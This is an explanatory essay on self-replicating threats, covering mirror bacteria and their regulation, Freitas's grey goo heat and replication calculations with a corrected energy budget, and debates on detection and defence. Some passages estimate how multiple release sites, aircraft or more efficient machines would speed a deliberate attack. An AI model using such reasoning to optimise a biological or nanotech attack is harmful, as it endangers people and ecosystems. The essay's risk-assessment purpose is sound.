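The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Geologists disagree about when they began, but most say it was before 2.5 billion years ago. For a long time, iron dissolved in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed the oxygen. It began to build up in the air between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago. Geologists know this because a pattern of sulfur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen disappears from rocks of that age. Oxygen then stayed at a small fraction of its present level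 for more than a billion years. It came close to the modern level only around 400 million years ago, about two billion years after it began to build up.

Cyanobacteria can double within hours or days, so slow growth can't explain the delay. Plants and algae today fix about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year and release about 280 billion tonnes of oxygen. At that rate, they could produce all 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen now in the atmosphere in a little over 4,000 years. But animals and microbes use up nearly all of that oxygen when they eat and break down the plants and algae. A small surplus remains only when mud buries some of the dead matter before anything can consume it, and volcanic gases and weathering rocks react with most of that surplus.

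Many of the microbes alive at the time had no defence against oxygen, which damages proteins and DNA. Their descendants live where oxygen doesn't reach, in mud, deep rock and the guts of animals. Microbes leave too few recognisable fossils for anyone to count the losses, though popular accounts often describe a mass extinction. Oxygen may also have destroyed methane, a greenhouse gas that kept the early Earth warm, and so helped to bring on an ice age. Other organisms benefited, because a cell gets about 15 times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by fermenting it. Animals could hardly exist without that gain. Oxygen also formed the ozone layer, which shields the land from ultraviolet light.

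The oxygen now in the air weighs about 500 times as much as all living things. Cyanobacteria and plants could produce so much because sunlight keeps arriving, and a population that has stopped growing can keep producing waste for as long as it does. The size of a replicator population is therefore a poor guide to how much it can change a planet. Machines could likewise keep changing the Earth after they stopped multiplying, contrary to what the forum poster who expected them to run out of resources assumed.

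### Evolved limits and designed organisms

The microbes that evolved over three billion years may also be a poor guide to what an engineer could build. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to survive, and it favours whatever leaves the most descendants in a particular place, which need not be the fastest or most widespread organism possible. Nahas writes in *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* that cells have to "retrofit" the genes they already have, while an engineer can start afresh.

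So far, however, engineers have made cells slower more often than faster. Nahas reports that researchers in California cut the genome of a small bacterium in half, and the latest version takes twice as long to divide as its predecessors. Another team expects a bacterium that now doubles in 20 minutes to take up to an hour once it is stripped down. In the largest speedup Nahas reports, researchers in South Korea reduced the doubling time of a slow strain of *E. coli* from 60 minutes to 56 by adding starting points for copying DNA.

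But a designed organism could be dangerous without growing faster than natural bacteria. Suppose natural bacteria divide at a rate of 0.5 a day and die at the same rate, so their number holds steady. A designed strain that divides at only 0.3 a day but dies at 0.1 would double every three and a half days. As it spread, it would use up nutrients, and the natural bacteria would dwindle because they divided more slowly than they died. The lack of nutrients would limit the designed strain too, but by then it would have replaced the natural bacteria.

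### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have identified one hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium, that might escape its enemies in this way. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and most experts think making one would take one to three decades.

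In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, along with a long technical report. They argue that mirror bacteria would work just like ordinary ones if they had food they could use, but that much of what kills ordinary bacteria depends on molecules fitting together. Natural phages could not infect mirror bacteria, many predators might fail to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might have no effect.

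The same mismatch could weaken the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. To make antibodies, it usually has to cut foreign proteins into fragments and display them to its own cells. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in the bodies of many species without being adapted to any of them.

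Food would still limit mirror bacteria. They would struggle to use many of the sugars and proteins that other organisms make, because those have the wrong handedness. They could live on molecules that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues conclude that many natural environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution and co-wrote the warning, raises the example of photosynthetic bacteria. Carbon dioxide, nitrate, phosphate and iron have no handedness, so mirror versions of these bacteria could use all four. They would also run short of iron in the same parts of the ocean as natural plankton.

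Such a limit would offer people little protection. If every person on Earth carried a gram of mirror bacteria in their tissues, the bacteria would weigh about 8,000 tonnes, or four billionths of the mass of living things. In ecosystems, too, mirror bacteria could spread at the expense of natural ones even when food is scarce, because so little would kill them, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026).

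The *Science* paper and the technical report differ in tone about how likely this is. In *Science*, the researchers write that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The technical report's abstract, which appears in *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), calls it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked by natural controls and infect an unprecedented range of organisms. Most of the researchers began as sceptics, and some had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

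### How strong is the warning?

Mirror bacteria would endanger people mainly by evading the immune system, and the evidence that they would do so is thin. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, since different molecules may provoke different responses. Neither set of experiments shows how a body would respond to a whole living cell made of thousands of different mirror molecules. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) adds that the sugar chains on cell surfaces, which help the immune system recognise intruders, already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland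 that laboratories could test whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria. His organisation offers grants for experiments that don't bring mirror life any closer.

Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. However, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) expects only a few existing antibiotics to work, and Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest the same. WHO agrees that new drugs and vaccines should be possible, but doubts that anyone could treat every affected species. Perrin's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about hospital patients, but offers very little reassurance about wild animals, forests and crops.

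Predators might eventually adapt to eating mirror organisms. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, an online essay written with the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, points out that fats have no handedness and that some organisms already have enzymes for mirror amino acids. A predator could live on the fats at first and evolve ways to digest the rest. The essay still predicts that mirror organisms would have a large advantage. Its argument is plausible for single-celled predators, which produce many generations a year, but trees and people could not evolve defences nearly as quickly. Phages would find it harder to adapt than predators would, because they need the host cell to read their genes, and a mirror cell could not.

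Participants in a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 disagreed about how dangerous self-replicating mirror cells would be in nature, according to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One concluded that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Participants also listed basic open questions, including whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors, how they would compete for nutrients and what would eat them.

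Another criticism is that much of the recent campaigning about mirror life has connections to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel discussion in Geneva, notes these connections and asks whose worldviews are shaping the agenda. The question is fair, but the source of the funding doesn't show that the biology is wrong. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had also hoped to make mirror bacteria, which gave them a professional reason to play down the danger.

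The case against making mirror bacteria doesn't depend on settling these disputes. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without mirror cells, so the cells would add little benefit, and a release might be irreversible. Adamala and colleagues consider weakening the bacteria so that they could live only in a laboratory, but warn that evolution, accidents or deliberate action could undo the safeguard.

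### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Scientists and officials largely agree that nobody should create mirror organisms, at least without strong new evidence that they would be safe. Participants at a biotechnology conference, the Spirit of Asilomar, signed a statement to that effect in 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Ireland reports that several US funders have also ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life. UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

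Experts have found it harder to decide which earlier steps towards mirror life to restrict. The UK government (2025) published a note from an expert meeting that distinguishes mirror molecules, which have medical uses, from anything that can replicate itself. The note warns that banning all research labelled "mirror life" could end useful work on drugs and materials. It records the views of those at the meeting, not government policy. Adamala and colleagues want to stop research aimed at making mirror bacteria and the production of certain key components, but want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. On the Geneva panel, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation, also preferred a few narrow prohibitions to a sweeping global framework.

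In February 2026, WHO concluded that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm while offering few foreseeable benefits. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. Its brief, *Mirror Life*, proposes a dedicated global forum to agree on which steps researchers should never take. According to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026), an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation have jointly declared that "such organisms should never be created", and the British government has committed to working on the risks, including through international talks.

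None of these statements is a binding ban. Fady wants scientific bodies to begin with a moratorium on research explicitly aimed at making mirror cells, and was disappointed in early 2026 that none had declared one. By July, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell were still under consideration, according to BBC Science Focus. For now, funders' refusals probably matter most, because making a mirror bacterium would take a large investment. That protection may weaken, because the UN board expects continued progress to lower the cost and let a wider range of people try.

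## Freitas's calculation for nanorobots that eat living matter

Mirror bacteria, like other bacteria, could live only on certain foods and at certain temperatures. The nanorobots in the grey goo scenario would take apart all kinds of living matter and use it as both building material and fuel. Freitas calculated how fast they could multiply and what would slow them down. His calculation is the most detailed test of the forum claim for such machines.

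### Drexler's warning and his change of mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made nanotechnology famous. He proposed "assemblers", tiny devices that would build objects by holding reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a self-replicator. In the passage that Freitas quotes, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that were tougher than real ones, ate anything, spread like pollen and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, that would crowd out real plants with inedible foliage. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster.

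Drexler knew that such growth needs supplies. In another passage, which the website English Gratis reprints, he calculated that replicators in a bottle of chemicals would outweigh the Earth in under two days, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". His original argument therefore already included the forum poster's point about running out. Grey goo is a danger because it would get its chemicals from living things.

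Drexler had stopped worrying about accidents by 2004, when he called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He now expected nanoscale machinery to sit inside a factory about as mobile as a desktop printer. Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free-living machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He regretted choosing such a catchy name, and thought the real danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology as they competed for wealth and power.

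Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny machine: moving around, keeping out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals, carrying its own blueprints and computer, breaking down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and building copies from them. A fabricator removed from a factory would have only the last of these abilities and would do nothing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix also argued that natural chemicals vary too much for one machine to feed on everything. University of Toronto Magazine illustrates their point with the difference between a dandelion and a lion.

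These arguments make an accident very unlikely, as Freitas had already concluded in 2000, but they don't rule out a deliberate attempt. Drexler accepts that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and Freitas and Merkle mention blackmailers and the kind of hobbyist who releases computer viruses. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), an astronomy paper about how a dead civilisation might look from far away, notes that Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance depends on wise engineers and restrained armed forces, and assumes that some civilisations would lack them.

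### Why the machines would eat living things

Most designs for nanomachines use diamond-like materials, which consist largely of carbon. Freitas takes living matter to be about 23% carbon by weight, compared with 0.03% for rocks in the Earth's crust. Living things contain hardly any aluminium or titanium, so they would be a much poorer source of material for machines made of compounds of those metals.

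Living matter also supplies energy, which ordinary rock mostly lacks. Each square metre of land carries around 10 kg of living matter, from which a machine could recover about 100 megajoules. Sunlight delivers at most a tenth of that to the same area in an eight-hour day. The machines would not run short of oxygen to burn the fuel, because burning all living matter would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

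Diamond holds more energy than the wood or protein it would be made from, so the machines would have to burn some of the carbon they ate to turn the rest into copies. Freitas concludes that they might never convert all of the carbon. The burned carbon would escape as carbon dioxide, though the organisms it came from would still die.

Freitas suggests that the highest near-term risk could come from simpler machines that eat a single uniform, energy-rich material. His main example is tyre rubber and road asphalt, because vehicles would carry the machines from one supply to the next. He puts the world's road asphalt at 3×10¹³ kg, or 0.6% of his figure for living matter. Phoenix and Drexler's point about chemical variety would not apply to such a uniform material, but the machines' maximum total mass would be far lower.

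### Copying in 100 seconds

Freitas bases his replication time on a molecular arm that Drexler had designed on paper. The arm contains 4 million atoms and would place about a million atoms or molecules a second. A nanorobot with two such arms, a small computer and the other necessary parts would contain roughly 70 million atoms. One arm placing one atom at a time would need about 70 seconds to place them all, which Freitas rounds up to 100 seconds.

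Moving the arms a hundred times faster might cut the time to one second, but Freitas doubts that any machine could work this way. The arms would give off much more heat, and heat causes errors. A force sensor of the size he considers would misread a very small force 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 16% at about 730 °C.

At 100 seconds per cycle, and with nothing else in the way, one nanorobot could turn into 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of machines in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. That figure ignores travel. A nanorobot without strong propulsion moves at about the speed of the wind, roughly 10 metres a second, and would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. The time falls with the square root of the number of release sites:

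spreading time ≈ (1/speed) × √(area of the Earth / number of sites)

Starting from a hundred evenly spaced sites reduces the month to three days, and starting from a million reduces it to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accidental release much more than an attack using aircraft. Growth would also vary with the amount of living matter in each place. By Freitas's figures, the oceans hold only 0.02% of the total.

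Scarce elements would slow the machines too. Freitas calculates delays of up to 13-fold for phosphorus, 19-fold for nitrogen, 26-fold for fluorine and 41-fold for sulfur. Even the full sulfur delay would lengthen the replication time from 100 seconds to only 68 minutes. At that rate, the 76 replication times that Freitas counts would take less than four days, if the machines could find enough sulfur in soil and rock to keep going.

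### Why heat stops exponential growth so early

Waste heat slows the machines far more. Freitas uses the Earth's heat balance, the formula that links a planet's temperature to the power it must radiate, to find how much extra power the surface can shed at a chosen temperature. Dividing the total heat of building the machines by that power gives the shortest possible time:

time = heat released / extra power the Earth can radiate

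Freitas takes his figure of 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of machine from Drexler, who estimated it for carbon chemistry in systems not designed to save energy. By that estimate, a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds would give off a megawatt of heat per kilogram.

In one of Freitas's examples, heat from the machines raises the Earth's average temperature to 300 K (27 °C), 19 degrees above the starting point in his model. At that temperature, the planet can shed about 5×10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. At a megawatt per kilogram, 5×10¹⁰ kg of machines would produce that much heat. A single nanorobot could multiply to this mass in under three hours if wind and scarcity did not delay it. By then, the machines would have converted only 0.001% of living matter.

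Exponential growth ends at that point. The machines could keep building, but to hold the planet at 300 K they could add no more than 500,000 tonnes of new machines a second, however many already existed. Each doubling would therefore take twice as long as the one before. Freitas counts about 17 more doublings, lasting about seven months in all. The first takes a couple of minutes and the last nearly four months, so making each machine copy itself faster would hardly change the total.

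His best-known result uses a stricter limit of about 4 °C of warming, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection in climate records. Under that limit, the machines would need about 20 months.

The machines would destroy their own food supply if they worked too fast, because their heat would not escape quickly enough. They would be sitting on leaves and wood, surrounded by a layer of still air. If all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. Water boils at 100 °C, and wood catches fire at around 230 °C. If the heat reached the oceans, it would barely warm them. Freitas estimates that burning all living matter at once would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the sea and land together by only a hundredth of a degree.

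### An error in the energy budget

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is too long because he overestimates the total heat. He multiplies 100 megajoules per kilogram by all 5×10¹⁵ kg of living matter, which gives 5×10²³ joules. But the 100 megajoules are the heat from making a kilogram of machine, and by his own estimate at most 23% of living matter can become machine. Multiplying by the mass of the machines instead gives 1.2×10²³ joules, which shortens the time from 19 months (the unrounded figure) to about four and a half. This smaller total is also close to the 10²³ joules that Freitas says living matter contains.

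The 20 months is the length of the whole heat-limited phase, because it comes from dividing Freitas's full heat total by the permitted power. That total covers more than all the machines, and the last doubling builds only half of them. Freitas describes the 20 months as the length of the last doubling, and says elsewhere that all the heat-limited doublings together take twice as long as the last one, which would make more than three years. Doubling the figure in this way would count the same heat twice.

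Newer estimates of living matter shorten the time again. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that living matter weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes without water. Roughly half of that is carbon, or about 5.5×10¹⁴ kg, which is half the amount Freitas assumed. Turning all of this carbon into machines at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5.5×10²² joules.

The fuel would run out before the machines had released that much heat. Dry wood yields 19 megajoules per kilogram, so 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry living matter would yield about 2.1×10²² joules. (Freitas's figure of 10²³ joules is higher because it applies the energy content of dry wood to a mass that includes water.) Without sunlight, machines this wasteful would run out of energy before carbon, because they would burn all living matter after building at most 2×10¹⁴ kg of themselves, less than half of what its carbon would allow.

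| Source of the heat | Heat released (joules) | Same energy in years of present human use | Time if the Earth warms by 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas: 100 MJ/kg for all living matter | 5×10²³ | 790 | 19 months |
| 100 MJ/kg for the machines only, with Freitas's carbon figure | 1.2×10²³ | 190 | 4.5 months |
| 100 MJ/kg for the machines only, with the newer carbon figure | 5.5×10²² | 87 | 9 weeks |
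| Burning all living matter, newer figure | 2.1×10²² | 33 | 3.5 weeks |

Only the first of these times comes from Freitas. The others come from applying his method, with its simplifications, to the smaller totals. In his model, the Earth can shed 10¹⁶ watts for 4 degrees of warming. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues give a figure of 3.22 watts per square metre per degree, which would reduce that to about two thirds and make each time about 50% longer.

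A larger uncertainty is that the model assumes the planet has finished warming, which it would not have done in a run of a few weeks. Freitas puts the heat capacity of the atmosphere at 5×10²¹ joules per degree, so 2.1×10²² joules would warm the air by about 4 degrees even if no heat escaped to space or entered the sea. The planet's average temperature therefore only loosely limits a fast run.

Local overheating is the tighter limit. Freitas also calculates how fast heat could pass through a centimetre of still air around the foliage. With the smaller fuel total, the machines would have to take about seven weeks to keep the foliage within 4 degrees of the air above it. Real leaves also lose heat by radiation and to moving air, so the machines could probably work somewhat faster. The best estimate for machines that kept warming this low is several weeks to a few months, rather than 20 months.

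### Hundreds of times faster than people

If the machines stayed within the 4-degree limit, they would release heat at about 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times the rate at which humans use energy. In three and a half weeks, they would use as much energy as humans now use in 33 years.

The difference is just as large for living matter. People take 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year from plant growth on land, according to Matej and colleagues. Machines that consumed 550 billion tonnes in three and a half weeks would take about twice as much every day as people take in a year. People have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants over the whole history of farming.

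In this case, the forum poster was right that the machines would run out of resources, but they would do so hundreds of times faster than people, not at the same speed. They would stop only when the crops, forests and animals were gone. People could not survive on what remained, even if the machines never touched a human body.

A much slower machine might never run out, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace regrowth. The human share of plant growth is about 2% of all living carbon a year, which falls inside that range. Nanorobots that ate no faster than people do might therefore slowly reduce the amount of living matter, or might only hold it at a lower level.

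### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

Within weeks, Finney (2000) criticized the paper in detail in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list. He praised the numbers but rejected the reassurance Freitas drew from them. The 20 months, he pointed out, apply only to machines that try to avoid notice until the end, and he called this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature was.

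Freitas's table supports this objection. Even with his overestimate of the total heat, the machines could finish their last doubling in about two weeks if they let the Earth heat up until water boiled, which would kill everyone before they finished.

Finney also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler's estimate assumed systems that were not designed to save energy, but a machine that has to hide its heat would need to be. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months in the 300 K example would shrink to about three weeks. With the newer carbon figure and the correct mass of machines, the time would fall to about 30 hours, although an attacker would need some 500 release sites for the wind to spread the machines that quickly.

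Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He agreed that the 20-month scenario was unrealistic but defended it as a limit. He argued that efficient machines would have to be slow. Cells waste little heat partly because they let molecules drift into place, whereas a machine that moves molecules quickly must spend energy to do so. He knew of no evidence that a system could be both fast and efficient, and he expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology.

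Both men used plants as a benchmark, because Freitas had calculated that plants dissipate 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. That number is a poor measure of waste, because it is roughly the energy that plants store in each kilogram of carbon. Dry wood contains 19 megajoules per kilogram and is about half carbon.

Microbes are a better comparison, and they support Finney's position. By Mehta and Kondev's figure, bacteria that double in minutes need only a tenth of the energy per kilogram that Freitas assumed. Bradbury could reply that bacteria start from convenient food and don't make diamond, but bacteria still show that a replicator can be both fast and fairly efficient.

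Drexler calculated that nearly reversible chemistry, which wastes almost no energy, might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. By Freitas's method, the last doubling could then take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling water or burning the food supply. Freitas adds that nobody has a design that could achieve this, and Bradbury calls it little more than a pipe dream until someone shows how to do it.

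### Could anyone build such a machine?

All these calculations assume that the nanorobots can exist. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought they could not. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it.

Smalley objected that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold whole molecules in position, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction, as they do when a ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) joins two building blocks.

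Smalley then argued that this comparison led to a different problem, because enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology uses. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. Mechanical devices would bring the reacting molecules together in a dry environment and keep all other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably must make up "a very, very short list".

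Six months later, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. The lack of endorsements proved little, since nobody had yet built much by Drexler's method either.

Experiments have since settled that part of the argument in Drexler's favour. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how researchers removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface by bringing a chosen atom up to a reactive molecule and pulling it away. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used a similar method to add carbon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle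 are among the co-authors.

The team works in a vacuum at 4 K, just above absolute zero. Cage-shaped molecules stand on three legs on a silicon surface, and each molecule holds up a pair of carbon atoms. A flat silicon chip hangs above them, with two reactive sites that the researchers have exposed. With the voltage off, they lower the chip until the carbon pair bonds to it, then pull it back. This breaks the bond between the pair and the cage, leaving the pair on the chip.

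This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers also attached new carbon pairs to ones already in place, and the hardest step in their four-step pattern succeeded in 84% of attempts. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

The company's other recent experiment supports Drexler's advice to change the reactants when a reaction goes wrong. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the same kind of molecule added carbon only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a molecule to remove silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of germanium at the point where the cage holds its load. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

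So dry, mechanical chemistry can be precise. Smalley's list has grown but is still short, and these experiments remain very far from a nanorobot. At a success rate of 93% per step, nine carbon pairs in a row would be placed correctly only about half the time. A machine of 70 million atoms, placed one by one, would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of containing no mistakes. Some mistakes would be harmless, and a machine could correct others, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed stray silicon atoms. In the carbon experiments, each molecule delivers only one pair, and chemists have to make the molecules in advance. The chip also depends on a microscope, a vacuum chamber and a refrigerator, none of which it can copy.

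Other objections concern operating outside the laboratory. The reactive molecules needed to build diamond would react with water and air, so a nanorobot would have to keep a vacuum inside its shell while constantly taking in food and expelling waste. Some gas would leak in with every delivery, and pumping it out would take energy. Dry parts this small also tend to stick together. Working in water with flexible, enzyme-like tools would solve several of these problems, but a machine that did so would be close to a living cell, and cells already do most of what such chemistry can do.

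Defenders of nanorobots reply that each of these problems depends on a particular design, and that an engineer could change several features at once. Evolution could not easily do that, so the absence of such machines in nature doesn't prove they are impossible. This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but nobody has shown how one machine could digest a forest, survive outdoors and copy itself in 100 seconds. Someone who doubts that diamond nanorobots will ever work could still worry about redesigned cells, which need no new kind of chemistry.

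### Detecting the machines and stopping them

Freitas argues that fast-replicating nanorobots could be guarded against because their heat would make them easy to detect. At a megawatt per kilogram, one tonne of them would release as much heat as a large power station produces in electricity. He recommends monitoring the Earth's whole surface with infrared satellites and investigating every new hot spot.

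People might have little warning. A tonne of machines that doubled every 100 seconds would take only 43 minutes to reach 5×10¹⁰ kg, the mass at which heat limits them worldwide. They could grow that fast only if someone had scattered them widely, because a tonne copying at full speed in one place would start a fire. It would have to spread over about 10 square kilometres to stay within the same heat limit. An accident at a single site would therefore give people more time than an attack from many sites.

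Machines that replicated slowly would be harder to detect. A population that doubled once a month would take about nine years to grow from one nanorobot to the newer carbon ceiling of 5.5×10¹⁴ kg. A year before reaching that ceiling, the machines would release about 5 terawatts, a quarter of present human energy use. Spread over the globe, that is a hundredth of a watt per square metre, far too little to stand out against sunlight and weather. But there would already be almost a gram of machines for every square metre of land, so anyone who examined soil or leaves under a suitable microscope could find them. Freitas therefore wants direct sampling as well as satellites. Bradbury adds that turning living matter into machines would change the light it reflects and the gases around it, which existing instruments could measure.

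Finney's most serious objection is that finding the machines doesn't stop them. Freitas imagines defending all plants, animals and other complex life with about 10²¹ monitoring nanorobots that would visit every cell roughly once a year. Together they would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking machines in the same paper waste more energy than plants do. An attacker might therefore be ready long before the defence was.

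Bradbury answered that defenders could start with simple tools. Breaking a complicated machine takes far less energy than building one, and he suggested beams of neutrons as a weapon. He expected prepared defences to take days or weeks to deploy, so it would hardly matter whether people had seven months or 20. He had first thought that 20 months meant everyone was doomed, but after considering the possible defences he decided that it left a wide margin of safety. The corrected energy budget removes most of that margin. If the machines need several weeks to eat the living world, a defence that takes weeks to deploy could arrive after they have eaten much of it.

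The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought a worldwide defensive shield of nanorobots "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone would try to deploy it. Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban on all research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences. They want monitoring, research on defence, and a ban on only the most dangerous machines.

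Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves outdoors, and Phoenix and Drexler later agreed that governments should prohibit them. Manufacturers could still use replicators that depend on a transmitter for their instructions, a design called the broadcast architecture. If these replicators escaped, operators could stop them from copying by turning off the signal.

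## Machines that would consume air, seabed or the planet's rock

Living things make up a tiny part of the Earth's material. By Freitas's figures, the sea and the seabed hold over 40 times as much carbon as all living matter. An engineer might also build machines from the most common elements in the crust. A replicator that could use these materials would have far more material available than grey goo, but it would usually be short of energy, because most of this matter has already reacted with oxygen and has little chemical energy left. The forum poster's argument about running out is therefore strongest here. Freitas examined three such machines, which he called "gray plankton", "gray dust" and "gray lichens".

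### Machines on the seabed

Large amounts of methane lie under the edges of the continents, either locked in ice-like solids or trapped as gas beneath them. Freitas puts the carbon in this methane at 1–2×10¹⁶ kg and the carbon dissolved in seawater at 3.8×10¹⁶ kg. Without a supply of oxygen, machines could not burn the methane, but they could react it with carbon dioxide:

CH₄ + CO₂ → 2C + 2H₂O

This reaction provides both building material and energy, but only 0.5 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon. If building a kilogram of machine takes 100 megajoules, the machines must process 200 kg of carbon to make one kilogram of themselves, and more than 99% of the carbon is left over. Using all the methane this way would produce only 1–2×10¹⁴ kg of machines, around a tenth of Freitas's ceiling for grey goo.

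Freitas suggests that the machines could bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks. Burning methane releases more than a hundred times as much energy per kilogram of carbon, so the ceiling would rise to roughly 10¹⁶ kg. Later estimates of seabed methane are mostly several times lower, which would reduce both ceilings in proportion. Either way, the machines would run short of energy before carbon.

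These machines would threaten people mainly if they later moved onto land in huge numbers, able to consume living matter. Freitas expects people to notice their heat long before that. He calculates that 20,000 tonnes of machines, spread over the whole ocean floor, would release 0.005 watts per square metre and warm the bottom water by a detectable one degree over 100 metres of depth.

That is too optimistic, because his formula treats the sea as perfectly still. Elsewhere in the paper he gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. By the same formula, this heat would already make the bottom water 10 degrees warmer over 100 metres, which it doesn't. Taking samples would work better, because the same 20,000 tonnes would put about 20 million machines on every square metre of seabed, roughly as many as there are natural cells of that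 size in the lowest millimetre of water.

### Dust that feeds on air and sunlight

Air contains plenty of nitrogen and oxygen, some water vapour and a little carbon dioxide, but almost no silicon, sulfur or phosphorus. An airborne replicator would therefore have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thinks this would be very difficult but possible in theory, since those four elements make up 91% of one of the three diamond-like machine parts he examined. Even plants, which get most of their mass from air and water, need phosphorus and other minerals from the soil.

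The machine would collect its carbon from carbon dioxide molecules that hit its surface. A larger machine catches more of them, but the amount of carbon it needs grows with its volume, which increases faster than its surface area. The copying time is therefore proportional to the radius. For a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), Freitas calculates that collecting enough carbon would take 3.4 hours. Collecting the nitrogen or oxygen would take less than a second.

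Energy gives a similar answer. The machine needs an amount of energy proportional to its mass and receives sunlight in proportion to its cross-section, so

time = 4ρER / (3feI)

Here ρ is the machine's density (2,000 kg per cubic metre), E is the energy needed to build a kilogram (100 megajoules), and R is the radius. The fraction of the surface that collects light is f (0.5), e is the efficiency (10%), and I is the strength of the sunlight (100 to 400 watts per square metre). A one-micrometre machine would need 3 to 15 hours of light to copy itself.

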